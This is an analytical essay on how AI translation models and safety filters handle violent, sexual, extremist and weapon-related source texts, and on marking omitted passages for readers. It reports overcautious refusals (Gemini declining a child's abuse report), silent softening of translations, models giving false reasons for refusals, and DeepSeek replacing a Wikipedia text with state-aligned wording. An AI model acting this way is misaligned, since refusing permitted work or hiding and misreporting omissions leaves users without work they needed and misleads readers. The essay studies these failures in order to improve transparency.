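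OpenAI doesn't define "limited". Its two examples are easy cases: translating a question about buying cannabis into German, and turning an alumni directory into a table of names and phone numbers. Neither helps a developer predict what the model should do with 20 pages of hate speech or a chemical procedure.

The rule also applies only to the model. OpenAI writes that it may block specific requests or monitor for unusual activity system-wide, and that the Model Spec doesn't cover these measures. OpenAI's systems could therefore block a translation that the model should provide under the Model Spec. The company also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

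The transformation rule conflicts with how some researchers count failures. Chu, Qu and colleagues gave models texts that broke OpenAI's rules and treated harmful translations as safety failures. Under the transformation rule, many of those translations would be correct behaviour if the texts weren't in the prohibited category and the user had shown no illicit intent.

### What changed during 2025

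The transformation rule has the same wording in the version that OpenAI (2025) published on February 12 of that year, but its rank has since changed. In February the rule was at the highest level of authority, then called Platform. OpenAI's own messages to a model in use, at the System level, had equal authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed the top level Root in September and placed it above System. Since then, even a system message from OpenAI is not supposed to override the rule. The restriction on erotica and gore moved from Platform to System instead, so OpenAI can vary it between products.

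OpenAI also changed how it wants models to refuse. Many of the sample refusals in the February version are only an apology. In the October versions of the same samples, the model usually states what it won't do and offers something close to it. For example, when a user asks for an explicit story about two people on a train, one acceptable answer in February was a tamer story with no comment. In the acceptable October answer, the model first says that it can't write explicit content.

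That opening sentence matters a great deal in translation because a tamer version misreports what somebody else wrote, whereas a tamer story may be a reasonable substitute for the one the user wanted. If a model applied the newer style of refusal to a source text but left out the explanation, or a clean-up script deleted the explanation, the result would be softening.

Unlike February's version, October's also requires a model to tell the user when local law has forced it to omit more than the document's own limits require. It has no such rule for passages that a safety filter removes.

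OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those updates mainly cover teenagers and false premises in users' questions. They list no change to the transformation rule, although both also mention small edits.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic relies more on general judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and character Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in Claude's training. It gives Claude rules of thumb for weighing helpfulness against other values, and says Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Anthropic may add guidelines on specific issues. It names medical advice, cybersecurity requests, attempts to get round the model's rules, and connections to other software as examples, but not translation.

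A developer can check a translation against OpenAI's rule and complain if the model breaks it. Anthropic's approach gives users less basis for a complaint, but it could handle unforeseen cases better, since the model's decision can depend on how dangerous a particular text is. Anthropic also runs separate classifiers, which can block a passage even if the model would have translated it.

Google's definitions for its adjustable filters are based on what a text contains and make no exception for text the user supplied. A prisoner's report of abuse can therefore count as harassment, as it did in the Ottoman memoir.

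Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. According to *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all issued detailed specifications, but nobody had systematically audited whether their models followed them. *SpecEval* breaks a company's document into individual statements, generates prompts to test each one and has language models judge the answers. OpenAI's transformation rule would suit this method because a judge could compare each translation with its source.

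### A war memoir

Suppose a historian asks a model to translate a chapter in which soldiers torture prisoners. Even if OpenAI's model counted this as extreme gore, the rules would allow it because the context is historical and because the user supplied the text, and either reason would be enough. All four premises of the permissive argument hold well enough. The historian may be unable to read the source, but learning what happened to an eighteenth-century prisoner doesn't help her hurt anyone. The model should translate everything without inserting a warning into the text.

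Only a sexual passage about someone under 18 would raise difficulty. OpenAI permits non-graphic references to sexual acts involving minors in educational contexts, so a model should translate a sentence recording that a soldier abused a girl of fifteen. The absolute ban would cover an explicit scene, even in a work of great historical value.

### A victim's statement to police

An adult woman might give police a detailed account of a rape in a language the officer can't read. OpenAI lists depictions of non-consensual sexual acts as sensitive content, and the transformation rule allows the model to translate them. Her statement may also contain names and addresses, which are restricted, but the alumni directory example shows that the model may process private data the user has supplied.

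When a woman reports a rape to the police, the translation needs to keep the details because they can determine which offence a prosecutor charges. Any obscene words the attacker used may also be evidence. Refusing to translate delays the investigation and may force her to repeat her account to an interpreter. Softening the language could do more damage, since an officer who read that the man "behaved inappropriately" might not realise that she had reported a rape. A full translation has almost no drawbacks, so a model has no good reason to refuse.

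### Extremist propaganda for a researcher

A request to translate a recruitment leaflet is harder to decide. A researcher who studies recruitment wants an accurate English version, and a supporter who plans to hand the leaflet out may want the same. Both already have the leaflet, but the translation would give the supporter's future readers a text they couldn't read before.

OpenAI's rules still favour translating. They put extremist material in the sensitive category, and the model should refuse only if the user reveals an illicit purpose, such as recruiting. That seems right for most leaflets. A movement that wants an English version can usually find a member who speaks English, while a researcher, a content moderator or a police analyst may have nobody to ask. A softened version would also mislead them about the group, as the 1933 American edition of *Mein Kampf* could mislead its readers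 about Hitler. Refusal might be right for a text that is unusually likely to incite violence, or during a riot, when delaying a translation by a few hours could save lives.

When the user supplies the propaganda, the transformation rule limits the output to the user's own material, so a rebuttal or any other comment belongs outside the translation, where no reader could mistake it for part of the leaflet. The October Model Spec does contain a sample answer in which the model quotes an antisemitic slogan, clearly labels it as propaganda and explains why it is dehumanising, and OpenAI marks the same quotation without critical framing as a violation. But in that example the user asked the model to supply the propaganda.

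### A weapon recipe

The permissive argument fails for dangerous instructions. A user who can't read them can't use them without a translation, and quoting them doesn't make them less dangerous. Translating them could also do far more harm than refusing many honest users.

OpenAI's text doesn't make clear whether a model should translate weapon instructions. They are restricted content, which the transformation exception covers, so the exception, read literally, would have the model translate them as long as it added and corrected nothing. But OpenAI also says that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate the creation of biological or nuclear weapons, and that the exception doesn't override its other policies. Where two top-level principles conflict, the model should "default to inaction". The safest interpretation is that it should refuse when a translation would give real help towards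 a weapon capable of mass killing. OpenAI would do well to state this explicitly, because its reason for the exception, that the user already has access to the content, is weakest in these cases.

A model needn't refuse to translate everything about weapons. A museum label for a medieval cannon, a news report of a bombing and a treaty on chemical arms don't help a reader make a weapon. Even with a dangerous document, a model could translate the harmless parts and say that the rest contains weapon instructions. A police officer trying to read a seized notebook would then know to call a specialist.

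Specialists need the full text, and the earlier calculation shows why they might be treated differently. If only one in a million requests from vetted police laboratories were malicious, the left-hand side would fall from 100 to 0.1, and translating would do more good than refusing. A provider could give such laboratories separate access, or the laboratories could use their own translators. A general chatbot has to treat the officer and the bomb-maker alike because it can't check who is asking.

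### Sexual text involving a minor

OpenAI prohibits this category absolutely, even in translations of text the user supplied. Its *Usage policies* separately forbid child sexual abuse material, "whether or not any portion is AI generated".

The ban is justified for text that presents a child as a sexual object. Such text does harm by existing and circulating, and every translation is a new copy for a new audience, even if the user already had the original and the model only repeated it. Copying it may also be a crime. An exception for good purposes would mostly attract people who wanted the material, and a chatbot couldn't tell their claims from true ones. Investigators sometimes have to read such text, but they are few, and their employers can provide trained translators or special systems. Providers have begun to serve these groups separately. Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes*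 describes a November 2026 announcement in which OpenAI offered vetted organisations a free image classifier for detecting abuse material and offered child-safety investigators guidance and training.

None of these reasons applies to a girl's report that someone assaulted her. She is reporting it to stop the abuse or have the abuser punished. A translation lets people who can protect her read the report, and a refusal may leave her with the abuser. Gemini failed to translate one such report, a single sentence from a fifteen-year-old, because it applied a protection meant for children. A filter that flags sentences containing both an age and a sexual act will make this mistake regularly, because reports of abuse nearly always contain both.

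OpenAI's rule is better because it allows non-graphic depictions within "personal harm anecdotes", including references to rape or abuse, so the model should translate the girl's sentence. The rule also calls for a factual tone, which is sensible when a model discusses abuse in its own words. In a translation, however, it could lead the model to replace a child's words for parts of the body with clinical ones, and a court may need the words she used.

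The other problem is that the rule allows only non-graphic accounts. A child's police interview may have to describe exactly what happened, since the charge can depend on it. As written, the rule would make the model refuse to translate the most detailed and useful part of the evidence. The reason for the limit is that someone could write an explicit story in the form of a statement, and a model that sees only the text may be unable to tell the difference. For an anonymous user of a public chatbot, the best available answer may be an open refusal with advice to contact the police or a human interpreter.

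That reason is much weaker when the customer is a police force or court, because the provider knows who is asking. But developers can't override a Root rule, so a police force that built its own translation system on OpenAI's models couldn't lift the restriction, even if it carefully controlled access. It would need a special agreement with OpenAI, human interpreters, or an open model running on its own computers. One such model, Qwen3, refused none of the Swiss court extracts.

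## How a missing passage should be shown to the reader

Even a justified refusal leaves a gap in the translation, and the reader needs to know it is there. Editors of printed books faced this problem long before translation software existed, and some marked their gaps well.

### Visible gaps in print

The Loeb Classical Library, founded in 1910, prints Greek and Latin works with an English translation on the facing page. Obscene books risked a ban at the time, so James Loeb told his translators to alter the offending parts, according to Harvard Magazine's *Some Classical Profanity*. The 1924 version of Aristophanes' *Lysistrata* softened a frank speech about a sex strike, and the 1913 Catullus left out the ribald sections.

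Other Loeb volumes translated some passages into a language other than English. Walter Ker's translation of the Roman poet Martial, *Epigrams* (1919), switches to Italian for the obscenities, according to The New York Review of Books. Greek passages about homosexuality often appeared in Latin, according to The Floating Library's *Loeb Classics* (2011). A reader who knew only English couldn't read these passages, but could see where they were and how long.

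A 1949 Catalan edition of Martial marked its gaps more plainly. *Bowdlerization of Classical Texts* (2018), a post on the classics blog Laudator Temporis Acti, shows an obscene epigram printed in full in Latin, with three asterisks in place of the translation. Readers were unlikely to mistake the asterisks for Martial's words, and anyone with some Latin could read the original on the opposite page.

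Numbering can also reveal a cut. An 1896 students' edition of Horace omitted some of his ruder poems, but the gaps were conspicuous because the poems are numbered, as the blog Waggish points out. An online version of *Martial, Epigrams* leaves out most of the obscene poems and explains this in a preface, but someone who reaches a single page through a search engine may never see it.

Newspapers have left white space where a censor removed text. French papers did this during the First World War, and the *Indian Express* ran a blank editorial in June 1975, after India's government imposed press censorship. A blank shows where text is missing and roughly how much, but not why. Newspaper readers who knew about the censorship could guess the reason, but someone reading a machine translation would probably take white space for a formatting fault.

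### Masks and tags in translation software

Commercial translation services already have ways to mark single words. Microsoft illustrates Azure Translator's options with a Spanish sentence that uses a swear word to describe a car.

| Setting | English result |
|---|---|
| No action (the default) | "What a [swear word] car" |
| Marked with asterisks | "What a `***` car" |
| Marked with tags | The swear word stays, between two tags |
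| Deleted | "What a car" |

The "deleted" setting deliberately removes words without marking the gap. The customer who chose the setting knows this, but the reader doesn't. Microsoft's *Translate (2025-10-01-preview)* lists the translated text, its language and sometimes its script as parts of the response, but no field that would report a deletion. Tags are the most useful option because they keep the word in the text, so a publisher can show it or hide it behind a button.

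Amazon Translate softens swearing by default and "chooses clean words", according to *Amazon Translate announces profanity masking* (2021), from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Customers can have the service replace any swear words that still get through with the string `?$#@$`. The string is always five characters long, whether it replaces one word or a whole phrase, so it shows where something is missing but not how much. AWS suggests the mask for subtitles and chat in games, where most readers will understand it.

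A translation without a mask is harder to interpret. Amazon can't detect profanity in every language it supports. If a customer translates a text into several languages at once and one of them lacks the feature, the service masks nothing in any of them, according to AWS's *TranslationSettings*. The service also never masks a word it has softened, so the reader has no sign of the change.

Masks can also mislead readers. DeepL Voice, which transcribes and translates speech, always masks profanity in its text, and users can't turn this off. It sometimes masks neighbouring words as well, especially in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. It can also mishear a name as an obscenity. DeepL therefore warns that asterisks don't necessarily mean anybody said something inappropriate. But a manager who reads a meeting transcript and hasn't seen this warning may well conclude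 that a colleague swore.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of their models

Masks deal with words. Anthropic has the clearest rule for whole passages that a model declines to translate. Under the company's constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The constitution rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should be open that it isn't helping.

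This is close to the rule for human translators, who may decline a job but may not quietly alter the message. It forbids softening the text without saying so, because a delivered translation implies that the source reads that way. Askell and colleagues also want Claude never to create a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements, and a translation with an unmarked gap can create one.

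Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but by default Claude should still be willing to tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

The constitution is less consistent about whether Claude should explain why it left something out. It lets Claude withhold its reasons, but it also lists delivering a watered-down version of a task "without telling the user why" among Claude's possible faults. In a translation, the reason matters less than whether the reader can tell that a passage is missing and where. An investigator who knows that sentence 8 is missing can have somebody translate it without knowing why it was left out.

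The rule applies only to the model, so it doesn't cover a block by one of Anthropic's separate classifiers. The rule also fits a conversation better than a pipeline, where the "user" is a program built to receive only a translation. If Claude adds a note saying it left something out, a clean-up script may delete it. Developers can avoid this by giving the model a fixed tag to put wherever it omits text.

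OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is most detailed on omissions that local law requires. Every response with such an omission must name the type of information removed and the reason, without revealing the content. The model must also identify anything it added for legal reasons. These rules would make a good specification for marking a gap in a translation, whatever its cause.

For other kinds of partial help, OpenAI relies largely on examples. In one, a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, and the model says it can't include the exclusion and then writes the rest. That works in a chat because the user sees both the notice and the advertisement. If the model translated someone else's advertisement this way, a person who copied only the translation would pass on a text that looked complete but was missing the racist condition. In a translation, the notice has to appear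 inside the text, where the missing words were.

### How people react to refusals

Dai and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which users generally preferred refusals with an explanation and an alternative over bare refusals. This supports showing a full notice rather than an error code. But a chatbot user who gets a refusal already knows that something is missing, while a reader of a translation may not have made the request and may not realise it. The notice people prefer may also not be the one they understand best.

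Dai and colleagues also found that models increasingly avoid open refusals. When asked to repeat Wikipedia articles, models sometimes began to comply, then stopped partway with an explanation. GPT-5 often gave a "neutral" summary instead, or offered to repeat the text with the graphic parts redacted. Offering a redacted version is fair because the user can turn it down.

DeepSeek handled the article on Taiwan much worse. In February 2025 it refused to repeat the text. By April it returned a different text that called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. Counting only refusals would make this look like an improvement, although the refusal was more honest.

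### The five parts of a notice

Readers need five pieces of information to decide whether they can rely on the translation and what to do if they can't. An adequate notice should include all five, but no single company has them all.

| Part of the notice | What it lets the reader do | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| That something is missing | Stop treating the text as complete | The provider, which signals the block |
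| Where | See which part of the account it affects | The developer, whose program ordered the segments |
| How much | Judge whether the rest is still usable | The developer, who has the source text |
| On what ground | Tell a filter from a technical fault, and guess at the content | The provider |
| How to get it | Have the passage translated | The publisher, who knows whom the reader can ask |

The ground can be surprisingly informative. The investigator in the earlier calculation began with a 50% chance that soldiers had killed someone, which fell to 9% when the translation mentioned no killing. Suppose again that the filter blocks half of all sentences about killings, but that each block now leaves a marker giving violence as the ground. If there was a killing, the chance of such a marker is 45% (0.9 × 0.5). If there was none, suppose that some other violent sentence would produce one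 5% of the time. An investigator who sees the marker should then put the chance of a killing at about 90%:

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9

Markers also let the investigator draw conclusions again from what a translation doesn't mention. If the translation contains no mention of a killing and no marker, the estimate falls to about 10%, and this time the investigator has good reason to trust it.

The notice should report the provider's code and not a model's explanation, which can be wrong. GPT-4.1 gave length as one reason for declining to repeat the Wikipedia article on the persecution of Uyghurs, but Dai and colleagues found more than 380 cases in which it repeated longer articles. Models also cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying.

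Filters that explain their decisions can be just as unreliable. Pakzad and Nissani's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three such filters on chatbots' answers to questions about asylum. One filter, Glider, criticised an answer for misusing several terms that didn't appear in it. When Glider scored each answer against the same policy in English and in Farsi, the two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 78 of 180 cases.

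A careful notice presents the reason for an omission as the filter's classification, with wording such as "The filter classed this sentence as sexual content" rather than "This sentence contains sexual content", which would be false if the filter was wrong.

### One paragraph delivered three ways

The difference shows in the second half of the invented witness statement, where the filter has blocked the sentence "They raped them there, my cousin among them."

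With a silent omission, the investigator reads:

> We slept on the classroom floor for nine nights. Each evening the guards called some of the women out to help in the kitchen. On the tenth day a truck took us to the border.

With a bare error, here in the wording that Dai and colleagues recorded from DeepSeek:

> We slept on the classroom floor for nine nights. Each evening the guards called some of the women out to help in the kitchen. Error 400: Content Exists Risk. On the tenth day a truck took us to the border.

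With a full gap marker:

> We slept on the classroom floor for nine nights. Each evening the guards called some of the women out to help in the kitchen. **[Sentence 8 of 10 is missing here (7 words in the original). The translation provider's safety filter blocked it as sexual content. The filter may be wrong. The original sentence is in Appendix A. Readers can request a human translation from the case office.]** On the tenth day a truck took us to the border.

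The bare error is better than nothing, but the investigator can't tell whether a word or a page is missing, or whether the computer simply failed. The full marker gives her good reason to suspect what happened in the kitchen, and an interpreter could translate the seven missing words over the phone in a minute.

The marker should be ordinary text, since colours and pop-up notes can vanish when a paragraph is copied into an email. A line at the top of the document should give the total, such as "8 of 10 sentences translated; the filter blocked sentences 4 and 8". That line shouldn't describe the rest as complete, because the pipeline can mark only the losses it detects, and it would receive no status code if the model softened sentence 5.

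### Who should do what

Providers should return a signal that shows whether a filter blocked the passage, the model refused to translate it, or a technical fault occurred, and that names the category. Most large providers already do much of this, though in different formats. They should also report deletions a customer has requested, because the program that displays the text may belong to someone other than that customer.

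The developer should keep that signal, number the segments and try to fill the gap before marking it. An operator can send blocked passages to a conventional engine, as NVIDIA's researchers did with their unsafe training samples. This takes little work on Azure, where developers can choose the engine for each request. Microsoft's service can switch to a general system automatically when the chosen model doesn't support a language pair, but the documentation describes no such switch for passages blocked by a filter, so the developer would have to write one. If the second engine also fails, the passage should go to a human translator. The finished document should show which sentences came from another source, as their style and accuracy may differ.

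The publisher, which may be a court, a charity or a news site, has to keep the marker visible to the reader, though an editor may be tempted to delete a bracket that interrupts a paragraph. Only the publisher can add the last part of the notice, the name of a person or office that can supply the missing words.

A failure early in the chain makes everyone else's work harder, but they are still responsible for doing it. If gateway software drops the provider's code, the developer can still see that the segment is empty and can write "Sentence 8 is missing; reason unknown".

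### The European rule on statements of reasons

European law already requires something similar of companies that store users' content. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes or restricts a user's content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must send that user a "statement of reasons". The statement has to set out:

- what the service did to the content, and for how long
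- the facts behind the decision
- whether software detected the content or made the decision
- the law or contract term that the service relied on
- how the user can challenge the decision

This duty probably doesn't apply to a blocked translation. A hosting service stores information that a user provides, whereas a translation service processes a text and returns a new one. Even if a website stores the user's document, a block only stops the translation and leaves the original untouched. The duty is also owed to the person who supplied the content, not to readers. If a social network's translation of a post dropped a sentence, the author would have lost nothing and the reader would have no right to an explanation.

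The Act is still a useful model for giving the reason for a removal and a way to challenge it. A gap marker could include the same kind of notice that the decision was automated, so readers would know that no person had judged the passage, along with instructions for making a complaint. The Act doesn't require services to give the position or length of the missing text, which matter less when a whole post is removed.

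### Objections to notices

Notices could clutter the text. The example marker is about 45 words long, so marking all 174 blocked sentences of Osman Agha's memoir this way would add nearly 8,000 words. A short marker such as "[sentence 8 missing, see note]" would add about 900 and leave the details for an appendix, and one marker could cover several neighbouring gaps. Most documents would need few markers or none. If a translation has hundreds of gaps, readers should be able to see that it is badly incomplete.

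Standard warnings create worse clutter. If every translation carried the sentence "some content may be missing", readers would learn nothing from it about the document in front of them and would soon ignore it.

Notices could also help people probe a filter by testing it until they find wording that gets through. But these people have the source text and can already see which sentences are missing from the translation. Even if the service reported only whether it had blocked a whole document, they could find the one offending sentence among 1,000 in about ten attempts by halving the text each time. Omitting notices therefore hides little from attackers, but it can keep honest readers who can't read the source from knowing that anything is missing. Stating the category of the blocked text reveals slightly more, but a provider can leave out the score and the word that triggered the block. For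 something like a weapon recipe, it can give a broad ground such as "restricted by the provider's rules". The Digital Services Act makes a similar compromise by exempting deceptive high-volume commercial content, which is roughly spam, from its requirement to give a statement of reasons.

Historical examples support the objection that notices draw attention to what is missing. The Floating Library observes that readers could find the salacious parts of a Loeb volume by skimming the English for Latin or Italian. Byron joked in *Don Juan* about an edition of Martial that moved the indecent parts to an appendix, which saved readers "the trouble of an index". This was a failure for an editor who wanted to keep schoolboys away from the poems. But a translation provider whose filter blocks a witness's account is not trying to keep readers away from it, and the passage needs their attention.

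Drawing attention to a missing passage can still hurt the people in the text. If a marker reads "blocked as sexual content" next to a woman's name, every reader of the file learns something about her that she may have wanted only the police to know. A careless reader might even think she had said something obscene. In such a case, the copy for general circulation could show only that a sentence is missing and how long it is, while the investigator's copy includes the category and the original words.
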